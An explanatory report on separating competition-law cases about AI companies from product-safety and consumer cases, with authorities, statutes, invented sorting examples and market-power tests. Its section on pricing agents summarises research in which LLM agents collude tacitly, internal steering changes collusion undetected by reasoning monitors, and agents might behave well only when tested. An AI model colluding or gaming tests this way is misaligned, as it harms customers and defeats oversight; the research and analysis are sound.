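# Market power or product risk: how regulators separate competition cases about AI from safety cases

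## Competition law, product-safety law and the authorities that apply them

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, restricts agreements, conduct and mergers that weaken rivalry between firms. The law on product risk is less unified and consists of consumer protection, liability for defective products and safety regulation. Both can apply to the same AI product. For example, the owner of Tern, an invented messaging app, has built an AI assistant into every chat window. Rival assistant makers complain that Tern no longer allows their bots, and parents complain that Tern's assistant gave their children dangerous dieting advice.

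The rivals are raising a market-power concern, which is that a firm or group of firms can escape or suppress competition and so harm customers. A firm has market power if it can raise prices or lower quality for a sustained time without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable. The parents are raising a product-risk concern, which is that the product injures or misleads people. Their complaint would be equally valid if twenty other apps carried an assistant like Tern's.

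In this report, an AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot or agent that a company offers to users, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Meta AI. It runs on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Competition authorities mostly use that term, while the EU's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI model" for nearly the same thing. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable of these models. Tern's owner doesn't have to be a frontier developer and may rent its model from one. The two companies would then have different duties under the AI Act, so a complaint would have to name the right one.

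### What competition law forbids

In both the United States and the European Union the prohibitions cover restrictive agreements, the misuse of a dominant position, and harmful mergers.

US and EU competition law both restrict agreements between companies. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws contracts and conspiracies in restraint of trade. The Supreme Court long ago limited this ban to unreasonable restraints, as the FTC (the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies) explains in its guide to the statutes. Read literally, the ban would cover every business partnership. Courts therefore weigh the harms and benefits of most agreements under the rule of reason. They condemn a few types outright under the per se rule, namely price fixing, market division and bid rigging. In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits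 agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition, but exempts those whose benefits reach consumers and that meet some further conditions. These rules would apply if Tern's owner agreed with a second messaging company that neither would carry a certain rival's assistant. Good motives do not exempt an agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists output restrictions, market allocation and the exchange of sensitive information among the antitrust concerns that safety cooperation between frontier developers can raise.

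The rivals' actual complaint against Tern concerns one firm acting alone. The relevant offence is monopolization under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, or abuse of a dominant position under Article 102 of the EU treaty. Under either law, whoever brings the case must prove that Tern's owner holds real power in some market and used it unlawfully, and proving both takes a long time. In one such case, in December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept rival assistants off WhatsApp.

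Mergers have their own statutes because authorities judge them by their likely future effects. Section 7 of the US Clayton Act, as the FTC summarizes it, prohibits acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", and companies must give the government advance notice of large deals. The EU Merger Regulation prohibits deals that would significantly impede effective competition. If Tern's owner had bought the leading rival assistant instead of shutting it out, merger law would have applied, and an authority could have acted before any customer paid a higher price.

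Neither size nor danger is an offence under these laws. The FTC says it is not illegal to have a monopoly, to charge high prices, or to try to win a monopoly by aggressive methods. A company breaks the law only when it gets or keeps a monopoly by unreasonable methods. EU law is somewhat stricter on price, since Article 102 lists unfair prices among the possible abuses, but dominance as such is lawful there too. Size can still bring extra duties. The EU's Digital Markets Act puts standing obligations on very large platforms, and a British statute of 2024 lets the UK authority impose similar obligations on firms it designates as having "strategic market status".

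Danger is simpler. If Tern's assistant harms children, that fact alone breaches no competition statute, however large Tern is. The parents need different law.

### Three branches of law on product risk

None of the three branches needs market power. A start-up with four hundred users can break all of them.

Consumer protection law governs how traders treat their customers, and it mainly prohibits misleading them. In the EU, the main text is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which national authorities enforce. In the United States, the FTC and the states share enforcement. On 14 October 2026, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. A similar suit against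 Tern's owner would depend on what it had told parents and what it knew.

Product liability is the branch that compensates injured people. It works mostly through private lawsuits, so there may be no authority involved. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. As Covington (2025) notes, it also covers AI and other software, and lets claimants recover for psychological harm. Both changes matter to Tern's parents, who under the older rules might have spent a year arguing over whether a chatbot is a product. Pinsent Masons points out that people can now also claim for injuries caused by a missing software update. A recital of the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) confirms that injured people may still sue under national law on contractual and certain other grounds. The directive does not help Tern's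 rivals, because the harm they suffered is lost business. In the United States, product liability is state law, and courts there have not settled whether software counts as a product.

Safety regulation sets duties that apply before anyone is hurt. For AI the main example is the EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation that bans some practices, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, requires openness about AI-generated content, and regulates the providers of general-purpose models separately. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and mitigate systemic risks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those duties. It can demand information and access to a model for testing, require risk mitigation, and request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement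 powers related to AI Act obligations*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Fines for abusing a dominant position in the EU can reach 10 percent of turnover. The AI Office describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool of choice, so formal cases may be slow to appear.

Much published material gives outdated dates because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of them. According to Cooley, the law was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. The schedule below follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which takes the amendments into account. The 2027 deadline for older models comes from the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), and the product liability date from EU Monitor's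 *Directive 2024/2853*.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI Act: the original list of prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act: duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act: most transparency duties; enforcement begins for general-purpose models, prohibitions and transparency |
| 2 December 2026 | AI Act: bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for certain older systems under the rule on synthetic content |
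| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive: deadline for national law |
| 2 August 2027 | AI Act: general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk systems listed by use (Annex III) |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk AI inside products that other EU safety law already regulates (Annex I) |

The Product Liability Directive has been in force since 8 December 2024, but claimants rely on the national laws that implement it. The 1985 directive continues to govern products that manufacturers put on the market before 9 December 2026. For years, then, a lawyer with an injured client will have to start by finding out when the product was put on the market, which is hard to establish for software that changes every few weeks.

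The postponement to 2027 and 2028 may matter little in a case like Tern, because a general-purpose assistant in a messaging app is not, on its face, one of the high-risk uses it covers. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine already applies. So does the Act's ban on exploiting children's vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm, though merely failing to stop bad dieting advice would probably not breach that ban.

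### Who holds which powers

A complaint goes to an authority, and authorities differ in which of these laws they can apply.

| Authority | Competition powers | Consumer protection powers | Product-safety powers over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Unfair methods of competition; mergers and other Clayton Act matters; civil cases only | Unfair or deceptive acts or practices | No AI safety statute; it reaches unsafe products through its consumer powers |
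| US Justice Department, Antitrust Division | Sherman and Clayton Acts, including all criminal prosecutions | None in this division | None |
| European Commission, competition department (DG COMP) | Articles 101 and 102; mergers | None | None |
| European Commission, AI Office (in DG CONNECT) | None | None | AI Act duties of general-purpose model providers, and some AI systems |
| European Commission, justice and consumers department (DG JUST) | None | Coordinates national authorities, which bring the cases | Policy on general product safety and liability |
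| UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Agreements, dominance, mergers, strategic market status | Decides cases and fines traders itself | None specific to AI; another office handles general product safety |
| Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) | Agreements, misuse of market power, mergers | Australian Consumer Law, mainly through the courts | General consumer product safety, including recalls |
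| Italian Competition Authority (AGCM) | Italian competition law and Articles 101 and 102 | Unfair commercial practices; fines traders itself | None under the AI Act; other national agencies supervise it |

Four of these bodies, the FTC, the CMA, the ACCC and the AGCM, hold both competition and consumer powers, so the fact that one of them is investigating a company is weak evidence of what kind of case it is. In July 2026, for example, the CMA had a consumer case open into whether Microsoft had misled customers of its 365 office software by obscuring a cheaper plan when it raised prices and added its Copilot assistant (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*). The CMA was also examining Microsoft's market power in business software, and in October Hale (2026) reported in *Microsoft set for further crackdown from UK competition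 watchdog over alleged dominance* that the company could receive a strategic market status designation. The CMA does not need to prove dominance in the consumer case.

Cases in Brussels are easier to classify, because the department involved usually shows which law is at issue. A letter from DG COMP concerns competition, and one from the AI Office concerns the AI Act. The division of work between the Commission and national authorities is more complicated. Massa, Grech and Scicluna explain that national market surveillance authorities enforce most of the AI Act, while the Commission enforces the duties on providers of general-purpose models. The July amendments widened the AI Office's enforcement role, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes, so older descriptions of who supervises what may be out of date.

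The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission share federal antitrust enforcement in the United States. Before investigating a matter, they use a clearance process to decide which of them will handle it. The GAO (2023), the audit office of the US Congress, found that conflicts between them were rare. Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges, and it generally reserves them for intentional and clear violations such as price fixing. The maximum penalties are $100 million for a company (more in some cases) and ten years in prison for an individual.

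Businesses and individuals bring most antitrust suits in the United States, according to the FTC, and the Clayton Act lets a winning plaintiff collect triple damages. Tern's rivals could sue under the Sherman Act themselves. The parents would have to rely on state law, because only the FTC can sue under the FTC Act.

### The two halves of Section 5

In the United States, one sentence of Section 5 of the FTC Act covers both concerns (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 45*, 2018). It declares unlawful "unfair methods of competition" and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The first phrase is competition law and the second is consumer protection.

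The Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 prohibited only "unfair methods of competition", and because of that limit the FTC lost a case in 1931 much like the parents' complaint about Tern. The agency had ordered the seller of an obesity remedy to stop advertising it as safe. In *FTC v. Raladam* the Supreme Court set the order aside because the agency had not shown that the advertising injured the seller's competitors. Congress added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" to the prohibition in 1938, and since then the FTC has been able to protect consumers without proving harm to competitors.

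When the FTC accuses a company of "unfair" conduct under Section 5, it could be making a competition claim or a consumer-protection claim, and the word has a different meaning in each. In competition claims, it covers whatever would violate the Sherman Act, together with some conduct that violates what the Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law* calls the "spirit" of that Act. In consumer-protection claims, the statutory test, set out in an overview by the FTC (2025), is substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The consumer-protection half of Section 5 also covers deception, which requires a material claim or omission likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably.

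The Federal Trade Commission's internal organization helps more in telling the two kinds of case apart. The Bureau of Competition handles unfair methods of competition, and the Bureau of Consumer Protection handles unfair or deceptive practices. For the latter, the consumer bureau may use only civil investigative demands, which can require written answers as well as documents and testimony. The competition bureau may use either those or ordinary subpoenas. A true subpoena therefore points towards a competition inquiry, while a civil investigative demand is consistent with either, though journalists tend to call both of them subpoenas.

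That happened in the autumn of 2026. The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers, an inquiry it had opened in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands of more than fifty pages each, which news reports called subpoenas. Curi's source described the focus as possible consumer protection violations. The reported list of requests fits that description, since it covers records of security incidents and safeguards, which bear on injury, and marketing materials and privacy policies, which bear on deception. Nothing on the list concerns market shares, rivals or distribution contracts, though the inquiry could easily be mistaken for an antitrust case because its two targets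 are among the largest AI companies in the world.

The halves also differ in what the FTC can do about a violation. It can order a company to stop under either half, but two other powers cover only unfair or deceptive practices. The first is to write general trade rules under Section 18, with civil penalties for those who knowingly break them. The second is to seek penalties from a company that knew the FTC had already condemned the same practice in a litigated order against someone else.

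The FTC could pursue Tern's owner under both halves of Section 5 at once, with separate teams and separate evidence. Settling the case that concerns parents would not resolve the one that concerns rivals. Section 5 provides that no FTC order relieves a company of liability under the antitrust acts.

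## Sorting a complaint about an AI company, step by step

A complaint about an AI company often mixes lost business, injured users and a general dislike of large technology firms. Six steps separate these.

1. State the conduct in one sentence. "Tern's owner changed its terms so that rival assistants cannot run in the app" describes conduct. "Tern is too powerful" does not.
2. Name who suffers and how. If two groups suffer different harms, split the complaint and take each part through the remaining steps on its own.
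3. Ask whether the harm would remain if the company had many equal rivals, all acting independently (the rivals question).
4. Ask whether the harm would remain if the product were safe and the company sold it honestly (the safety question).
5. Choose the statute, and then an authority that can apply it.
6. Refer whatever is left over to a body that can deal with it.

The rivals question and the safety question together give four possible results.

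| | Harm would end if the product were safe | Harm would remain if the product were safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm would end with many equal rivals** | Both | Competition |
| **Harm would remain with many equal rivals** | Safety | Neither |

The two questions help sort complaints, but they are not a legal test and appear in no statute. A result of "competition" means only that competition law is worth checking.

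### Six invented complaints

| Complaint | With many equal rivals | If the product were safe | Result | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halden rents computing power to most AI developers in its region. It launches its own assistant and triples the price for two developers of competing ones. | Harm ends, because the developers would change supplier | Harm remains | Competition | Article 102 in the EU or Section 2 of the Sherman Act in the US |
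| Fixby, a start-up with 3,000 subscribers, offers a home-repair assistant. It told a customer to mix two cleaning products that give off poisonous gas. | Harm remains | Harm ends | Safety | A product liability claim, and a consumer authority if Fixby advertised expert checking |
| An image generator imitates a living illustrator, whose pictures its developer copied for training. | Harm remains | Harm remains | Neither | A copyright claim |
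| A small assistant maker loses half its subscribers after a larger one halves its price, which is still above cost. | Harm remains | Harm remains | Neither | Nowhere |
| Wardbook supplies most of a country's hospitals with patient records software. Its new assistant leaves allergies out of summaries, and Wardbook stops other companies' assistants from reading the records. | The blocking harm ends, the allergy harm remains | The allergy harm ends, the blocking harm remains | Both, as two cases | A competition authority for the blocking, a health-product regulator for the summaries |
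| Solvig buys the only other good assistant in a small language. It then dismisses the staff who tested answers for dangerous advice, and bad medical answers multiply. | Harm probably ends, because users could leave | Harm ends | Both, on one set of facts | Merger or dominance law, and consumer or liability law |

The price cut does not by itself make a competition case, even though the complainant is a competitor. Customers are paying less, and losing customers to a cheaper product is a normal result of competition. It could become a competition case if the larger firm had priced below cost to drive the smaller one out and raise prices later.

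Wardbook's case shows why step 2 comes early. If Wardbook corrects the summaries, the hospitals still can't use another company's assistant. Opening the records would solve that problem, but Wardbook's own assistant would still omit the allergies. Somebody who files the whole letter with one authority will probably get an answer about only one of these problems.

Solvig's conduct could support both a competition case and a consumer case. Firms compete on quality as well as price, and careful testing is part of an assistant's quality, so a company that can let that quality decline without losing users may be exercising market power. If an internal email showed that a manager approved the dismissals because users had nowhere else to go, a competition authority would read it as evidence of market power, and a consumer authority would read it as evidence that Solvig knew what it was doing.

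### Where the two questions mislead

The rivals question includes the words "all acting independently" to account for cartels. Suppose twelve equal assistant makers agree on a minimum subscription price. This is price fixing, which is illegal in the United States under the per se rule, even without proof of market power. Without those words, the harm would seem to survive the presence of many rivals, and the table would wrongly direct the complaint away from competition law.

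The safety question includes "sold it honestly" to cover cases like the CMA's consumer case about Microsoft's 365 software, in which nobody claims that the product is dangerous. If the question covered only danger, the answer for these cases would wrongly be "neither".

A harder problem is that both questions concern a market nobody has observed. Solvig would probably have kept its testers if it had feared losing users. But rivalry can also push developers to release products sooner and test them less, in which case more rivals would mean more bad answers. When the result depends on such a guess, it is safer to keep both routes open until there is evidence.

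### How authorities have drawn the line

On 23 July 2024, the heads of four competition authorities in the EU, Britain and the United States named three main risks to competition in their *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024). A few companies could control the chips, computing power, data and expertise that AI developers need. Large digital firms could extend their existing power into AI, partly through their control of distribution. They could also use partnerships and investments to neutralize potential competitors.

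The statement lists consumer risks under a separate heading. They include the deceptive or unfair use of people's data to train models, and failure to tell customers when a product uses AI. The officials gave this part to the CMA, the Justice Department and the FTC, which have consumer protection powers, and left out the European Commission. Under the same heading, the officials warned that firms that train models on their business customers' data could expose competitively sensitive information. That risk arguably belongs under competition, because a model that reveals one retailer's plans to another harms rivalry between them. The officials also promised to scrutinize closely any claim that making AI products work with one another requires sacrificing privacy or security.

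Vestager, Khan of the FTC and Kanter of the Justice Department had all left office by February 2025, but their agencies have mostly kept to the same division. The FTC's competition work included a January 2025 staff report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. That September, the agency demanded information from seven companies about how companion chatbots affect children, and its 2026 inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and others is also about consumers. The Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, in August 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission opened competition cases about Meta's WhatsApp terms and Google's use of publishers' content for AI.

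*AI Foundation Models* (2023), which opened the review of the sector by Britain's CMA that May, lists "areas not in focus" that other bodies were better placed to handle. These include artificial general intelligence and AI alignment, harmful online content, intellectual property, data protection and effects on jobs. The list also includes a detailed assessment of chip supply, plainly a competition subject, which the CMA took up the following year. A topic's absence from a review may therefore reflect only how the authority planned its work. The CMA did keep some safety questions in the review, as it meant to examine whether market incentives led to "accurate and safe" models that met companies' duties under consumer law.

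The CMA published its findings that September under the same title, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), and accepted that effective competition alone does not guarantee good outcomes. An update, *AI Foundation Models* (2024), placed safety outside the authority's direct remit but described how safety and competition affect each other. Burdensome safety rules can create barriers that only large firms can overcome, though well-targeted rules can give customers the confidence to try new products. Competition can also give firms a reason to compete on safety.

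In March 2026 the CMA published, within days of each other, *AI and collusion* (2026), which deals with pricing software under competition law, and guidance on AI agents under consumer law. Consumer law applies in the same way whether a customer deals with a person or a machine, according to SCL's *CMA issues guidance on agentic AI and consumer law* (2026). Pinsent Masons adds that a business is responsible for its agents even when another company supplied them, and that the CMA had opened a competition investigation shortly before it published the guidance. The CMA is also studying agents with the British regulators for finance, data protection and communications, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI and consumer markets*.

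A US report from July 2024 applied the same separation to a policy question. President Biden had asked the Commerce Department whether the government should restrict open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download and run. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, by the department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, assessed public safety and competition in separate chapters. Both chapters focused on the marginal effects of open release, meaning those beyond what closed models and older technologies already cause.

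The same facts count as risks in one chapter and benefits in the other. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot take it back or watch how they use it, and an attacker can strip out its safeguards. But because the developer cannot take the model back, a start-up can build on it without fearing that a competitor will cut off its access. The competition chapter also cautions that open weights do little for a company that lacks data and computing power, and that a large firm may release a model to make its own technology the standard. The NTIA kept the two assessments separate instead of combining them into one score. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out permanently, and it recommended monitoring.

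Later work in the Commerce Department has mixed the subjects more. In a single evaluation, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones on performance, cost, security and adoption. Security is a matter of product risk, while cost and adoption relate to the market. NIST, the standards institute that houses the center, announced that DeepSeek's models lagged on every count.

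The argument intensified after the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a cheap and capable open-weight model, on 16 July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes a proposal to ban Chinese models on cybersecurity grounds. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, objected that the leading closed developers wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. His complaint is about rivalry, but it fails at step 5 because US antitrust law generally leaves companies free to ask the government for a law that would hurt their competitors. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) instead proposes requiring every model, wherever it comes from, to pass safety tests before it reaches the market. This would still base the decision on product risk, though the CMA's warning about rules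 that only large firms can afford would apply. The federal tests are voluntary for now, and Park (2026), in *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review*, reports that they don't cover open-weight models.

### Agents that learn to keep prices high

Suppose two online shops each tell an AI agent to set prices that maximize profit, and the owners never speak to each other. Each agent learns that cutting its price only leads the other to cut too, and both prices settle well above the competitive level. Economists call this tacit collusion. The customers suffer a competition harm, but the agents' behavior causes it, so the table classifies the case as "both". In practice neither body of law fits well, because the competition rules on agreements apply only if the firms made one, and a high price is not a product defect.

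The CMA, following the legal scholars Ezrachi and Stucke, sets out four situations in which software can weaken competition. Firms may agree to fix prices and use software to carry out the plan, as two online poster sellers did in a British case of 2016. They may also pass sensitive information to each other through a shared pricing service. Both are familiar offences. In the third situation, separate programs react to each other so predictably that competition softens, and in the fourth, advanced agents learn to coordinate by themselves. These are harder cases because Britain's ban on restrictive agreements covers them only where the conduct amounts to an agreement or a concerted practice. In a market investigation, however, the CMA can impose remedies without showing that the firms reached any understanding.

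*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), by researchers at Mila, IBM and Tara Research, tests the fourth situation. Two agents sold similar products in a simulated market for 300 rounds, and the researchers repeated the experiment 20 times. Most runs used a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each product cost $1 to supply. The researchers calculated the price that fully competitive firms would charge and the price that a monopolist would charge, and then measured how far profits had moved from one towards the other:

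profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

When the instruction was simply to maximize profit, each firm earned 27.36 per round, compared with 22.30 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly. Each firm's gain over competition was therefore 0.44 of the gain possible under monopoly (5.06 ÷ 11.45).

| Condition | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
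| Competitive benchmark | $1.473 | 0 |
| Monopoly benchmark | $1.925 | 1 |
| Told to maximize profit | $1.669 | 0.44 |
| Also told that someone will monitor its behaviour | $1.619 | 0.28 |
| Told to maximize profit and avoid collusion | $1.900 | 0.19 |
| Also given a definition of a cartel | $2.068 | 0.01 |
| Steered internally towards competition | $1.494 | 0.01 |

Telling the agents not to collude raised prices almost to the monopoly level, even though profits fell. The researchers conclude that the extra text had made the small model worse at pricing. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, responded better to the same instructions. The CMA advises businesses to consider writing explicit anti-collusion constraints into their prompts, but these may work with a strong model and backfire with a weak one, so a business would have to test them.

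The researchers also altered the model's internal activity while it reasoned, which moved the profit gain between 0.01 and 0.78. The change was not visible in the model's written reasoning. When the model judged that reasoning for signs of collusion, its estimate stayed at 32 to 34 percent, and a panel of seven models did not detect the shift either. An investigator who obtained such an agent's instructions and reasoning logs might therefore find nothing incriminating.

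The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. It counts any profit above the competitive benchmark as collusion, whereas the legal test depends on how the profit came about. Most runs have two firms, and the CMA cites work by Keppo and colleagues in which larger and more varied groups of agents colluded less. There is some evidence from real markets, including a study of German petrol stations that used pricing algorithms, but the CMA describes the field as young and without a consensus.

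The proposed remedy, borrowed from product safety, is to require an agent to be certified before it can make market decisions. Examiners would keep their tests secret, judge the agent by its prices and profits, and test it against varied opponents. Changing its instructions or retraining it would void the certificate. One acknowledged weakness is that an agent might recognize the test and behave well only then, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did.

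They also answer several objections. One is that shop managers may lawfully watch each other's prices, so the proposal would hold software to a stricter standard than people. The researchers reply that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people find it hard to sustain, and that machines remove this difficulty. Another objection is that authorities can already infer coordination from market data. They reply that high prices have many innocent causes, which an authority can't distinguish from coordination without evidence of intent. This second reply also counts somewhat against certification, because an examiner can calculate the competitive price in a simulation but not in the real market where the agent will work.

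No current law requires such a certificate. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers pricing in life and health insurance but not in shops, so certification would need new legislation. For now, a complaint about colluding pricing agents should go to a competition authority, even though the fault is in the product.

Shopping agents, which choose products for buyers, are a different case. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated six sellers, a platform that ranked their products, and an agent that chose among them. The agent was a formula with biases that other researchers had measured in live models, above all a preference for products near the top of a list. In one earlier test, Claude Sonnet 4 picked from the top half 77 percent of the time. Over 20,000 rounds, the platform and the sellers learned by trial and error what earned them the most.

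When both the platform and the sellers learned, the value buyers got from their purchases, net of price, fell by 37.1 percent. When only the platform learned, it fell by 27.0 percent, and when only the sellers learned, it rose by 9.6 percent, because the better sellers could afford more persuasive descriptions. The separate effects add up to a fall of 17.4 percent, so the other 19.7 points came from the combination. The platform decided which products reached the favoured positions, and the sellers' wording then made those positions profitable. With an unbiased agent, the extra harm was only 0.7 points.

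Affonso calls this collusion, though the platform and the sellers are not competitors and never communicate. The safety question has a clear answer, since a better agent would end most of the extra harm. The rivals question can't be answered from the simulation, because Affonso varied the number of sellers from 4 to 36 but always had one platform. Consumer law is the better starting point. Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) reports that the CMA thinks an agent that steers or misleads consumers against their economic interests is likely to break consumer law. Affonso suggests certifying shopping agents for resistance to bias and making platforms liable for rankings that exploit it. The simulation provides some support for platform liability, since the sellers' tactics hurt buyers only when the platform ranked products entirely by what sellers paid.

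### Passing a matter to another authority

An authority that finds something outside its powers may be able to pass it on, and sometimes must. Article 74(2) of the EU AI Act requires national market surveillance authorities to give the Commission and the national competition authorities a yearly report of any information from their supervision that may be of interest for applying competition law. If the authority inspecting Wardbook's assistant found the terms that keep other assistants out, it would have to include them in that report.

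A yearly report is slow for a company losing customers now, so Wardbook's rivals should write to the competition authority themselves. The article does not require that authority to open a case or to report safety problems back to market surveillance authorities. The reporting duty applies to market surveillance authorities, so it does not clearly cover everything the AI Office learns about general-purpose models, although the AI Office and the competition department are both part of the Commission.

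Referral can be simpler where one body holds several powers. The CMA told companies in its 2023 launch document that it might use information from them under its competition or consumer powers, or share it with other regulators, within the limits of the Enterprise Act 2002.

A competition authority sometimes needs to decide a question that belongs to another regulator. The leading EU ruling is *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, case C-252/21. In February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, ordered Facebook to stop combining users' data from its other services and outside websites without their voluntary consent. It treated the practice as an abuse of dominance, partly because it found that Facebook had breached the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Meta replied that only data protection authorities could decide whether it had breached the GDPR.

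The EU Court of Justice ruled on 4 July 2023 that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR when it needs that finding to establish an abuse of dominance. The breach does not prove the abuse by itself, but it can be an important clue that the company was not competing by normal means. The authority must also cooperate with the data protection regulators. If they or a court have already ruled on the same or similar conduct, the authority cannot depart from that decision, though it may draw its own conclusions under competition law. If the regulators are still investigating, or the law is unclear, the authority must consult them first. It may go ahead if they raise no objection or do not answer within a reasonable time. Meta, whose German case led to the ruling, withdrew its appeal there in October 2024.

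The ruling concerned data protection, but its reasoning would probably extend to a breach of the AI Act, because the cooperation it requires rests on a general duty in the EU treaties. An authority pursuing Wardbook for abuse of dominance could then rely on a safety breach if the breach had helped to keep other assistants out of the market. The authority would still have to prove that Wardbook was dominant, so the ruling would not help in a case against Fixby, which has only 3,000 subscribers.

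## Proving a market-power case

Whoever brings a competition case about one firm's conduct usually defines a market, shows that the firm has power in it, identifies the conduct, shows that it harmed competition, answers the firm's justification and then chooses a remedial order. Merger cases follow much the same sequence, except that the authority predicts the harm. Price-fixing cases in the United States skip most of these steps.

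### Defining the market

A relevant market is the set of products and places that customers treat as substitutes. The standard tool for finding it is the hypothetical monopolist test. Regulators ask whether a company that owned every product in a proposed market could profitably raise the price by a small but lasting amount, usually 5 percent for about a year. If it could, the products form a market. If too many customers would leave, regulators add the alternatives those customers would choose and repeat the test.

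Suppose assistants for lawyers cost €20 a month, and each subscriber costs €8 to serve. A monopolist with 1,000 subscribers would earn €12,000 a month. At €21 it would earn €13 per subscriber, so the increase is profitable if at least 924 stay. If 120 would switch to general-purpose assistants, the monopolist would earn only €11,440, so the market has to include those assistants.

The test is fairly easy to apply to Halden, the invented company that tripled the price of computing power for two competing developers, because computing power has a price and developers of large models cannot use ordinary processors instead. The CMA has provisionally defined a real market in a similar way. According to a footnote in its *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), it treated computing on AI chips as a different market from standard cloud computing in a separate inquiry into cloud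 services.

Testing whether users would switch after a 5 percent price rise is harder for AI assistants, because many are free. Authorities can ask instead what users would do if the product got worse. The US Merger Guidelines of 2023 allow for a "worsening of terms" other than price, and in 2022 the EU's General Court accepted a quality version of the test in the Google Android case without requiring an exact figure. But it is unclear what a 5 percent fall in quality would be. Halving the number of free messages is easy to measure, and users notice it at once. They may not notice that medical answers have become less reliable, so their staying doesn't show that they lack alternatives.

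Assistants also change every few weeks, so a year-long price increase would span several releases, and assistants that are close substitutes at the start may not be by the end. Because quality varies by task, two assistants may be interchangeable for drafting emails but not for programming, which suggests that what the public sees as one market is several.

Courts have dealt with free, fast-changing products before. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the FTC's monopolization case against Meta, largely because TikTok and YouTube belonged in the same market as Facebook and Instagram. Some of the evidence came from outages and bans, which showed where people went when an app was unavailable. Outages of AI assistants could provide similar evidence, though an hour-long outage would be weaker evidence than a permanent change.

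The test has an older weakness in dominance cases. A firm that already charges a monopoly price may be unable to raise it further without losing customers, so the test can make distant products look like substitutes. Economists call this the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 US case about the wrapping material.

### Measuring power

Authorities usually start with market share. US courts rarely find monopoly power in a firm with less than half of sales. EU law presumes dominance at about 50 percent, and the European Commission has said dominance is unlikely below 40 percent. A high share matters less if customers can switch easily or new firms can enter, so authorities also look for barriers such as scarce chips, long contracts and the cost of rebuilding a product around another model.

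Market shares in AI depend heavily on the measure and the date. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic's share of business use of language models through programming interfaces rose from about 12 percent in 2023 to 32 percent by early 2026. OpenAI had 25 percent and Google 20 percent. Shares that change this fast are weak evidence of lasting market power. A count of consumer visits would give a very different ranking, and Besanson warns that web-traffic services can differ by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on the same measure.

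For mergers, authorities also measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares. It runs from near zero to 10,000 for a monopoly. If four firms hold 40, 25, 20 and 15 percent:

40² + 25² + 20² + 15² = 1,600 + 625 + 400 + 225 = 2,850

If the last two firms merge, their combined 35 percent share adds 1,225 to the index instead of the 625 they added separately. The index rises by 600, to 3,450. The rise equals twice the product of the two shares, here 2 × 20 × 15.

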